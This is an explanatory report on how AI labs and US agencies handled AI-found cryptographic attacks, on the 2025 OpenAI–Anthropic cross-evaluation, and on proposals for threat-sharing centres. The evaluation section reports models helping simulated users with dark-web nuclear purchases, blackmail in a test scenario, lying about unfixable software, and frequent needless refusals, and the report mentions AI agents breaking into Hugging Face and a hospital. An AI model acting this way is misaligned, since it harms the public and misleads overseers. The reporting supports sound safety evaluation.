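CIRG's members come from universities, research institutions and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. They include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, and Vaikuntanathan. All serve in a personal capacity. The group offers to review advances in breaking codes, advise on how to disclose them and help affected organisations prepare.

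The review group appears to be only advisory. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found nothing on the group's website about how it chooses incidents, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority. It apparently can't require a lab to submit a discovery or delay publication, or require a bank to replace its encryption.

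The group's main strength is its expertise. It could give a verdict on the day the papers were published because Anthropic had shown them to several members two weeks earlier. One weakness was that Anthropic chose who saw the drafts. Some members specialise in lattices and had a professional stake in the subject's reputation, but they were also the people most likely to find a mistake. Publishing both the papers and the assessment reduced the problem because other cryptographers could then check them.

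### What the lattice papers found

Both of NIST's main post-quantum standards use structured lattices, grids with a repeating pattern that makes keys shorter and calculations faster. An attacker might also be able to exploit the pattern. Anthropic's main paper describes a way for a quantum computer to do so, but the method beats existing attacks only on keys far larger than any in use.

An attack can be faster in theory but useless in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps to break a key of size *n*, and a new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times 2 to the power of *n*/2. For a key of size 200, the old attack takes 2²⁰⁰ steps and the new one takes 2¹¹⁰⁰. The new attack is faster only for keys larger than size 2,000.

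Cryptographers would still care about the new attack. It would show that larger keys add less security than they had thought, and someone might later find a way to eliminate most of the extra computing resources it needs.

CIRG concluded that Anthropic's attack "falls far short" of breaking either standard. Against real keys, it would need much more computing power than the best known attacks, which are already impractical. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the attack would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. Reviewers told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, the basic units of such a machine. That number also has 302 digits, so the two figures probably come from the same calculation. A computer that size would need many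 more atoms than the observable universe contains.

The group expects researchers to improve the attack, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the group, thought the gap between the theory and a practical attack would remain very large.

Anthropic tried to extend the method into a practical attack and failed. It still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest algorithms of their kind, but said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern and are slower to use.

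The assessment recommended that organisations:

- continue moving to post-quantum cryptography
- choose the highest level of security that an application can support
- combine methods that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both
- design systems so that engineers can replace one method quickly

The first recommendation makes sense despite the finding against post-quantum standards, because organisations that stopped adopting them would be left with RSA and similar methods, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. CIRG member Daniele Micciancio made this point in comments relayed by The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice.

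### Two government statements on one day

The lattice papers might have ended the panic, but on Wednesday 2 December the NSA urged people who run or supply the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The same day, it issued a second, calmer statement with CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

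| | NSA advisory | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | NSA | NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office |
| Main audience | owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems | companies and infrastructure operators generally |
| Danger | AI discoveries and quantum computing are a "significant threat" | AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" |
| Action | list vulnerable systems, upgrade them, and isolate those that staff can't fix at once | technology companies, chipmakers and infrastructure operators to coordinate a faster move |
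| Which methods the discoveries affect | not given | not given |

Reuters reported in The Business Times' *'Do not ignore this'* that it could not reconcile the two. Strictly speaking, they are compatible, because the joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. A discovery that endangered one uncommon method today would fit that wording, and so would one that endangered most of the internet in three years. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* paraphrased the agencies as saying the danger was neither immediate nor widespread, which is more reassuring than what they wrote.

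The two statements also have different audiences. Military equipment may stay in service for decades, and some of its security is built into hardware that engineers can't easily update, so a threat several years away already matters to anyone buying it now. From 1 January, US rules would in any case require new purchases for national security systems to resist quantum attack. But the NSA signed both statements and could have explained how they fitted together, instead of leaving most readers to guess.

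Late that night, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a joint statement supporting the government's guidance and urging organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces the text.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that "we were briefed on something", that it was "a big deal", and that he could not yet give all the details. Asked which systems were affected, he told people to assume anything that used RSA or elliptic curves. According to Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, he later added that "we're not doomed" and that there was still time before any techniques became public. Cloudflare moved its own deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027.

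Cryptocurrency prices fell after the companies' statement, and on Thursday Bitcoin came close to a two-year low. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so Prince's answer applied to them. They could not tell whether they needed to act that week or within several years.

### What is confirmed

The secrecy has left claims of very different quality circulating together.

| Claim | Evidence by early December |
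|---|---|
| Claude models found a theoretical attack on structured lattices | published papers, with an outside assessment |
| Several AI companies told the government about findings that affect cryptography in use | official statements, without details |
| Cloudflare received a briefing on something other than the lattice papers | Prince's posts |
| OpenAI told staff not to use its models on code-breaking problems | press report of an internal message |
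| Some 256-bit elliptic curves may be weaker than people thought | one cryptographer's reading of the NSA's guidance |
| AI has broken RSA | rumour only |

Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's lattice research. The agencies seem unlikely to have meant only that research, because the NSA mentioned several companies, its guidance still recommends the lattice standards, and Prince said his briefing was a separate matter.

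The clearest hint about the other findings is a list of methods that the NSA told operators to find and remove. It includes some that are widely used to protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. Root.cz's Czech report *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* says the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks this may be a reason to abandon certain 256-bit elliptic curves sooner, particularly P-256 and Curve25519.

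His reading is plausible but far from proven. The government does not currently approve any of the listed methods for national security systems, so removing them could be routine. Another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, said any claim that 256-bit curves were broken was a hypothesis, and thought the warning was serious but no reason to panic. In the guidance, the NSA also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that staff can't yet upgrade. It probably would not have done so if it knew that someone could break RSA keys of that length, so Prince's advice to treat all RSA as affected may have been a precaution.

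### Who briefed whom

The public record does not show how the briefings worked. The NSA said that AI companies had come to the government to disclose their discoveries responsibly, but gave no names or dates. Prince did not say who had briefed Cloudflare. It could have been the NSA or one of the labs.

No published account describes a meeting at which labs, agencies and firms such as Cloudflare examined the findings together. Somebody organised the companies' statement, since the companies posted nearly identical messages within hours and Elon Musk said that he had been busy and "missed the request to include SpaceX". (Some versions listed SpaceX anyway.) But companies can agree on a short text by email, so this is poor evidence of a meeting.

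Hours before Anthropic published its papers, two Democratic members of Congress, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, had sought something close to that. They asked the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee to hold a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI, CISA, NIST and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. It is unclear whether the chairman agreed. The briefing was meant to let lawmakers question the labs, and MeriTalk's article mentions neither outside cryptographers nor the companies that would have to do most of the upgrading.

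Foreign governments may have known less. Germany's cybersecurity agency told AFP on 2 December that it could not rule out AI undermining current encryption. The head of Britain's cyber agency said the American warning reinforced the need to move faster, in a measured way. These comments do not show that either agency had seen the findings.

### How well the labs and the government handled it

The labs' critics have fairly little to complain about in the handling of the lattice result. Anthropic gave reviewers two weeks, and the public got the papers and an independent assessment on the same day. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, objected that a result with no immediate implications for security gave Anthropic "little reason to keep it secret for so long". His objection is stronger in hindsight than it was on 16 November, when the reviewers still had to confirm that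 the attack was harmless. The AES result had taken nearly a month to check. But announcing the lattice result as soon as the reviewers were sure would have spared many people an alarming weekend.

Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, puts more blame on the commentators and thinks they should have waited for the disclosure. That is a lot to ask of people whose banks or savings might be at risk. Experts also criticised Anthropic for staying silent while the rumours spread. Without revealing any mathematics, it could have said on Friday, as Aaronson did, that the coming result endangered no system in use.

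The undisclosed findings are harder to judge. The engineers who handled the 2008 DNS flaw also hid its details, but they had a patch ready and a date for publishing everything. In December 2026, post-quantum standards already existed, so the government could recommend them as the remedy without explaining the flaw. This was a sensible way to start, but the upgrade takes years, and nobody announced when the details would follow. Meanwhile, capable attackers learned from the warning that there was something to find, and got ideas from the NSA's list about where to look.

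The findings that alarmed officials also have no known independent review. Twenty-one named cryptographers had judged the lattice attack impractical, but the public had to trust the agencies and Prince on the more serious warning. CIRG members with security clearances could perhaps have reviewed the evidence in private and published a one-sentence judgement on how urgent it was. Some may have reviewed it, but no such judgement has appeared.

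Rival labs cooperated more quickly than they had over the summer's break-ins. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each kept an agent break-in from the public for days or weeks, yet all three signed the same statement within hours of the government's advice. Signing carried little risk for them, since it required no admission of fault, and some of the other signatories sell cloud services to organisations that will have to upgrade. Telling the government about an unpublished discovery was a bigger step, because a lab that does so gives up control over when the news comes out. The available accounts don't show whether the labs also told one another.

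### Cryptographers ask for access

Some cryptographers want to do more than review what labs choose to show them. Peikert argued on 20 November, before the group appeared, that labs should give academics access to their strongest models and enough computing time to test encryption with them. He also wanted labs to publish their failed attacks. Months of failed attempts by a strong model are useful evidence that an algorithm is sound, but a lab that publishes only its successes withholds that evidence. He warned that the resulting uncertainty could push organisations to abandon sound methods.

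Anthropic partly met his second request ten days later, when it reported that it had failed to turn its lattice attack into a practical one. Vaikuntanathan praised the company for trying and told NPR that such attempts were the only thing that would make people trust cryptography more. OpenAI's reported restriction has the opposite effect, because researchers who aren't allowed to give a model these problems can't report that it failed to solve them.

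With wider access, more people might also find a dangerous attack, and thieves would have more places to steal it from. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the same worry about the labs, given their recent security failures. Labs could reduce the risk by inviting cryptographers to work on their premises, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood in August. By early December, no lab appeared to have publicly offered the academics such an arrangement.

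## Trust between rival labs: OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models

Rival labs have already given each other the kind of access that Peikert wanted for academics. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. In 2026 their lawyers worked on a contract for more such tests, but there is no sign that the companies carried them out.

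### The tests of 2025

Each lab reached the other's models through an API, which lets outside programmers send requests to a model directly. They tested only models that were already public, which excluded GPT-5. Each lab also relaxed some of the external filters that block dangerous requests to its models, because these would have interrupted the tests. The evaluator Apollo Research helped arrange the exchange.

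Anthropic's largest test was mostly automated. One copy of Claude played the user in long invented conversations, and another scored the replies, usually without being able to see which company's model had written them (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*).

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. They helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials on the dark web, plan attacks on sporting events and develop spyware. The tester had first given them standing instructions that encouraged compliance, after which a direct request was usually enough to get their help.

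OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude would follow its instructions, resist jailbreaks, invent facts or deceive people. In one test, staff took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. Claude scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but when staff read the answers, they found that grading errors explained most of the gap. But they also found that Claude was more likely to answer a harmful question if the question asked how people had done something in the past.

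| Test | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3 about 4%, Claude Sonnet 4 under 1% |
| Blackmail in an invented scenario | Anthropic | o3 9%, o4-mini 1% |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | perfect scores for o3 and both Claude models |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% |
| Scheming (13 tasks, 100 runs of each) | OpenAI | almost no difference between the two companies |

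"Scheming" here means taking a forbidden action or lying about it afterwards. In one task, OpenAI asked a model to fix software that could not be fixed and checked whether it would falsely claim success.

These scores don't reliably show which lab's models were safer. Anthropic ran many of its tests on software designed for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming tasks by looking for situations where its own smaller models misbehaved, which may have made OpenAI's models look worse. Both labs warned readers against exact comparisons.

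The reports are more convincing as evidence of candour, because each lab published results favourable to its rival. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI found Claude slightly better than o3 at following a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to override them.

It is harder to show that the exercise made any model safer. Anthropic reported that its next model, Opus 4.1, was much better at refusing misuse, and OpenAI reported similar progress with GPT-5, but both improvements might have happened without the exercise. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities. Neither company seems to have named a specific flaw that it learned of from the other.

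The two labs also differed on whether to repeat the exercise. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought standard testing software would make the next round easier still. Anthropic found the coordination took a lot of work and expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its testing. It preferred to publish its test materials so that anyone could use them.

### The dispute over access

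News broke on 1 August 2025, after the tests but before the labs published their reports, that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic's complaint that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service by using its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. The terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products.

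OpenAI replied that comparing other companies' systems was standard industry practice. Its spokeswoman called the decision disappointing, "considering our API remains available to them", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests.

That promise is hard to apply because Anthropic can't tell from a request alone whether OpenAI wants to make its models safer or more competitive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had compared the models' answers on coding and creative writing, but also on self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. If OpenAI learns that Claude handles a conversation about self-harm better than GPT-5 does, it can use that result to make GPT-5 both safer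 and more competitive.

MEXC reported that Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI said the ban was unrelated to the joint tests, and that Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. Both companies still published their reports on 27 August, so the researchers' cooperation survived the commercial dispute, although they had already done the testing by then.

### The contract that nearly came about

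The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on 21 September 2026 that the two labs had negotiated a second round of tests of each other's models. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a South Korean summary of the report, says lawyers for both companies were completing a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each lab would have given the other API access to its commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* adds that the deal excluded unreleased models.

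Some published accounts leave open whether the deal failed, and none gives a reason for its failure. The Information's source did not know whether the labs had completed the deal before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a podcast's summary that the labs had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the talks as still under way.

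Anyone could already pay to use the models the labs were discussing, and the promise not to keep data would have further reduced the risk of a tester copying its rival's model. Fear of copying is therefore a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

Liability may have mattered more. At a conference on 15 September, Elon Musk proposed that competing labs should review each other's models before release. He argued that a company that ignored a rival's warning and released its model anyway would face "enormous" liability. Musk expected this to make labs take warnings seriously, but it could also give a company lawyer a reason to avoid receiving any. Ehsan similarly argues that a lab that volunteers for outside tests collects written warnings that its competitors don't have. Liability can't be the whole explanation, because both labs had published faults in each other's models in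 2025 without any apparent legal trouble.

The contract would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the attack involved unreleased models, which Anthropic would have had no right to test. Musk's version would have covered some of those models but would also have meant showing a competitor a product weeks before its launch.

### Evaluators between rivals

A lab may be more willing to show its unreleased models to an evaluator than to a competitor. In 2026 METR ran a pilot with four rival labs, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In principle, each lab could tell METR things it would keep from the other three. METR could also notice if two labs had the same problem, but only if the terms let it compare what it learned at each company.

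In September Dario Amodei proposed going further by having evaluators work inside the labs with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this on 12 September, and OpenAI promised to match it. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

Three weeks later, the labs were asking for more control than those phrases suggest. Citing two people familiar with the talks, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what the evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened, at least with some evaluators.

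Anthropic disputed part of that account. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would decide their own methods, conclusions and publications. It kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports, but said it would remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major cuts.

Anthropic's distinction is practical, since a new firm could reveal something sensitive by mistake. But its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, it could block its own first embedded review. Anthropic had not settled Faculty's access or reporting terms when it announced the choice, and it is unclear whether the work has begun. OpenAI signed its agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November, with narrower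 access than Sam Altman had promised.

The labs also feared that evaluators would carry secrets to their competitors. Reuters reported that the labs had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect trade secrets but make it harder for an evaluator to notice that two labs had the same fault. A compromise might be for one organisation to send a separate team to each lab and have the teams share only descriptions of dangerous faults, with no details of how either company trains its models.

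### When a lab gains by sharing

Simple arithmetic helps explain why rivals might share a warning or keep it to themselves. The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has measured these quantities for real labs.

Suppose labs A and B agree to exchange one safety report a month. Each lab gains *b* from reading the other's report and loses *c* by sharing its own, where *c* includes the work, the embarrassment, the legal risk and the help given to a competitor. Each lab's net gain is therefore *b* − *c* in a month when both share.

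Each lab values future months less than this one, because the exchange may end and companies prefer benefits now. It values next month at *d* times this month, the month after at *d*² times, and so on, where *d* is between 0 and 1. All future months together are worth *d*(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

Now suppose that lab A secretly keeps back this month's report. It still receives lab B's, and it saves *c*. But there is a probability *q* that lab B finds out and ends the exchange for good, in which case lab A loses the value of every future month. Its expected loss is *q* times that value. Lab A does at least as well by sharing when the expected loss is no smaller than the saving:

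*dq*(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *c*

With *b* = 10, *c* = 4 and *d* = 0.8, the future exchange is worth 24. Lab A saves 4 by keeping quiet, so sharing makes sense if the chance of discovery is at least 4 in 24, or one in six. If *c* doubles to 8, the future exchange is worth only 8, and lab A has a reason to share only if discovery is certain. The table keeps *b* at 10 and varies the rest.

| Cost of sharing (*c*) | Weight on next month (*d*) | Value of future exchange | Lowest chance of discovery (*q*) |
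|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 24 | 1/6 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 2/3 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 18 | 4/9 |

A lab that planned to withhold every report would face the same threshold as one that withheld a single report.

The calculation assumes that both labs have something equally useful to share every month, that they know all the numbers, and that lab B never makes a false accusation. It also assumes that each lab cares only about itself, so it leaves out the hospitals and water companies that a warning might protect. Staff who care about protecting them would share more often than the calculation predicts.

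Equal benefits are probably the least realistic assumption, because a leading lab may teach its rivals more than it learns from them. If lab B's reports are worth only 5 to lab A, and lab A still loses 4 by sharing, the future exchange is worth 4 to it. Lab A would again have reason to share only if it were certain that withholding would be discovered, and the arrangement would depend on the lab that gains least from it.

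Economists found a similar problem in ordinary computer security. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) showed that firms could get the same protection while spending less if they shared information, but that each would be tempted to use the others' information and withhold its own. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) found that sharing was more valuable between firms with similar products. This is encouraging for AI labs, since a trick that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often works on another. But similar products also make it easier for customers to leave a company that has admitted a fault, which raises *c*.

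### What could change the calculation

The 2025 exercise was an easy case for cooperation between rival labs. The models were public, so each lab gave up little by taking part. Both labs published on the same day, so each could immediately see whether the other had kept its word, and neither needed the prospect of another round as a reason to cooperate. But neither could easily check whether the other had left out something useful.

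Warnings about a lab's own failures are much easier to hide. In 2026 OpenAI and Google each knew about an agent break-in for weeks before the public did. No known agreement required either company to tell its rivals, so these cases don't test the formula, but they suggest that *q* can stay low for weeks, even for a serious incident.

Promises to share are also hard to check. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their 2023 commitments to the White House, one of which was to share information about dangerous capabilities. The average score was 53%, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest. The researchers counted only public disclosures, so some companies may have shared more in private. A rival would know what it had received, but it could not tell whether a lab that shared nothing had found nothing or was hiding a discovery.

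Evaluators could raise *q*, because they can find a report that a lab has withheld. But a discovery affects the exchange only if the other labs hear about it. Reuters saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Under such terms, an evaluator might learn that lab A had hidden a warning from lab B and be unable to tell lab B. The labs could address this by letting evaluators notify a named person at each company without publishing anything.

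Regular meetings would probably raise *d*, since a lab that knows there will be a meeting next month has more to lose then. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in mid-September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). If those contacts become routine, the labs will have a stronger reason to be honest each time. That reason could weaken if one lab expected to pull far ahead and no longer need the others.

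Legal protection could lower *c*. In the example, cutting *c* from 8 to 4 lowers the required chance of discovery from certainty to one in six, so even partial protection might make a big difference. But the protection would have to be narrow. A law could stop plaintiffs from using the fact that a lab shared a warning against it, while leaving it liable if it knew about a danger and did nothing. If the law also excused doing nothing, labs would share more warnings but have less reason to act on them.

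In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that AI developers would find it easier to cooperate if they trusted each other, shared the benefits, and had less to lose when a partner broke its word. A lab could limit its losses by sharing minor findings first, and more serious ones only after its rival had shared findings in return.

### When cooperation becomes collusion

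The conditions that keep labs honest with each other would also help them run a cartel. Companies that secretly agree to raise prices need regular contact and a way to catch anyone who undercuts the rest. A monthly safety meeting could provide both. The formula also applies to a cartel, because *b* could be the profit from higher prices.

Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the main US law against agreements that restrict competition. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down AI development. They based the complaint on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of development would require a waiver from competition law and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

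Amodei had asked for the waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits on pace (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Such limits might make AI safer, but competition law is relevant because they would also restrict what customers can buy. Warning a rival that a certain prompt makes its model write malicious code does not limit customers' choices, so the labs' lawyers should find it much easier to defend, provided that nobody at the meeting also mentions release dates or prices.

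Critics' broader complaint doesn't depend on a secret agreement. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks and others feared safety rules that would entrench the largest companies. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models they control, and they stand to gain if governments scrutinize downloadable models more closely. Amodei is right to argue that a developer can't withdraw or repair a model after releasing it for download, but his argument also supports restricting his competitors.

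Mutual testing could have the same effect if customers or regulators came to expect it. Ehsan warns that two dominant labs could end up certifying each other, which would make it harder for new companies to enter the market but would not make anyone much safer. A small lab might have no rival willing to test its models and no staff to spare for testing a rival's.

The 2025 exercise avoided most of these problems because the labs published their results. Anthropic was also releasing several of its tests to other developers, so a smaller company could run them on its own models without joining the exchange. It is unclear whether the 2026 contract would have required either lab to publish anything.

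## Proposals for a standing body that can meet within days

Lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic spent months on a contract for testing each other's models, and it is unclear whether anyone signed it. Rival labs would need such terms ready before an emergency. Several proposals would create a body to hold them, but as of early December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly proposed or announced a quickly convened meeting of several days where labs, agencies and evaluators would examine a cyber, biological or infrastructure threat together.

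The announcements closest to a proposal for a standing body that can meet within days concern other matters. At the White House meeting of 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first review by their board committees by 31 January, according to CNA, but those dates apply to each company's own controls. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised to invite the main labs to talks about the industry's efforts to slow the pace of development, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Later that month, the Commission and the leaders of 21 countries called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

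On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the US government should be able to halt a model that is too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026). A government with that power would still need a way to work out within days whether to use it.

### A fusion centre for classified threats

The most detailed proposal is the AI threat fusion centre in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026). Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes the June dispute over Fable as a "pickup game" in which the government and Anthropic made up the rules as they went. Her centre would combine secret intelligence about people who want to do harm with the labs' evidence of what people ask their models. For example, an agency might know that an extremist group is buying laboratory equipment, and an AI lab might have noticed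 a customer asking odd questions about a pathogen, but either fact might mean little until someone connects the two.

Labs would send the centre suspicious patterns of behaviour, dangerous prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do. They would withhold trade secrets and any logs that identify users. The government would share threat assessments in return and run classified tests of the models. Neither regulators nor police could use the information a lab sent to punish it.

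The rule on logs protects privacy but makes it harder to connect cases. If two labs each suspend a customer for similar requests, the centre would want to know whether it was the same person. The labs could send the customers' email addresses in a coded form that reveals only whether they match, though a careful criminal would use a different address at each lab.

Hersman would start with biology, where government and industry have no established channel. She sets no level of danger at which members must meet and reserves no place for independent evaluators. She mentions a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, for a reserve corps of vetted experts whom the government could call up. Evaluators with clearances could perhaps join an emergency meeting through such a corps.

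She hoped officials would use a presidential memorandum of 5 June, which gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with AI companies. That period has passed, and it is unclear whether the agencies created anything like the centre she proposed.

### A sharing centre for the industry

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, which would spread information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the centre, with help from CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office. The plan did not explain how the centre would handle an emergency.

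The centre does not seem to have opened, since *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still recommended creating one. The researchers interviewed specialists, held a workshop with 14 people from industry, government and civil society, and asked seven more experts how hard each idea would be to carry out. Information sharing ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging American AI. Incident-response plans ranked third for cost-effectiveness. These rankings come from a small group, and another 14 people might have chosen a different order.

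Three of the authors work for Irregular, the contractor involved in the tests that led to several of the summer's break-ins. They disclosed that some of their recommendations could bring the company business, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The sharing centre is not one of the recommendations they disclosed. The summer's events also support their case for it, because Irregular worked with four labs that had no obvious way to share information with each other.

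Their centre would admit frontier labs, companies that use AI on a large scale, and government bodies. Members would report near misses as well as incidents, and would get early warnings before anyone had the full story. Fees, and perhaps a duty to report, would stop companies from taking information without giving any. (The Frontier Model Forum's May brief warned that reporting duties can discourage voluntary sharing, so the centre would have to write such a duty carefully.)

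Gekker and colleagues also come closest to defining a trigger. When an incident affected several organisations, analysts from the members would work together from a plan agreed in advance. The plan would specify who could order drastic steps. For example, a lab might cut off access to a model or restore an earlier version, while its customers disconnected the affected software. If nobody at the meeting has the authority to order these steps, they may spend hours looking for an executive who does.

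### Plans made in advance in China

Chinese emergency law divides the handling of any disaster into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied these four phases to generative AI, listing ten types of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues say they care more about preventing incidents than responding to them, and they want regulators to go further on prevention and early warning. Each developer would state beforehand how it will test for dangerous abilities, which results would count as a warning, and what safeguards would then apply.

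Under a voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, a model that approaches a "yellow line" gets more oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release.

Setting thresholds in advance saves time, because a company that has already decided how to respond doesn't need a meeting first. But a threshold only helps with dangers that someone foresaw. The approach also relies on each company's own plan and its reports to the state, so it does less to help rival companies compare evidence.

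The World Internet Conference report, led by researchers from Beijing and the University of Cambridge, puts more weight on joint work. It recommends that countries and companies coordinate incident reporting and response, with duties that match what each party controls. For instance, a lab would restrict its model, and the operator of an app built on that model would warn its users.

| | Fusion centre | Action Plan's sharing centre | Field-wide agenda | Chinese guidance and proposals |
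|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who calls a meeting | undecided; government and companies would govern jointly | undecided; Homeland Security leads | probably the centre's staff | each company starts its own plan, under state oversight |
| Trigger | none set | none set | an incident affecting several organisations | a severity level or a capability threshold |
| Who is admitted | agencies and frontier labs, mainly through cleared staff | infrastructure sectors; the labs' role is open | labs, large users of AI and government | AI providers and authorities |
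| Secrets | classified rooms, shareable summaries, no identifiable user logs | undecided | access tiers, anonymised reports, limits on use | reports go to the state rather than to rivals |
| Product | threat assessments, classified tests, warnings | shared threat information | early warnings, repair advice, joint plans | containment, then a review of the response |

### What American law protects

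A lab that reports an attack may worry that someone will sue, that competition authorities will suspect collusion, that a journalist will obtain the report through a public-records request, or that a regulator will use it as evidence. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses all four worries for two kinds of information: "cyber threat indicators", which are signs of an attack, such as the address of an attacker's server, and "defensive measures", which are ways to stop an attack.

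Sharing under CISA 2015 is voluntary. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists an exemption from competition law for sharing between companies, protection from some lawsuits, and an exemption from public-records laws. Companies also keep trade secret protection and legal privilege for the information they share, and federal agencies can use that information mainly for cybersecurity. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) also mentions safeguards on regulatory use.

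The Act protects the sharing of information but not the conduct behind it. If a lab's agent broke into a hospital, the lab could send the agent's technical traces to other labs under the Act, but the hospital could still sue over the break-in. A warning that a customer wants help with a pathogen would probably get no protection, since it isn't about a cyberattack. This gap supports Hersman's decision to start with biology.

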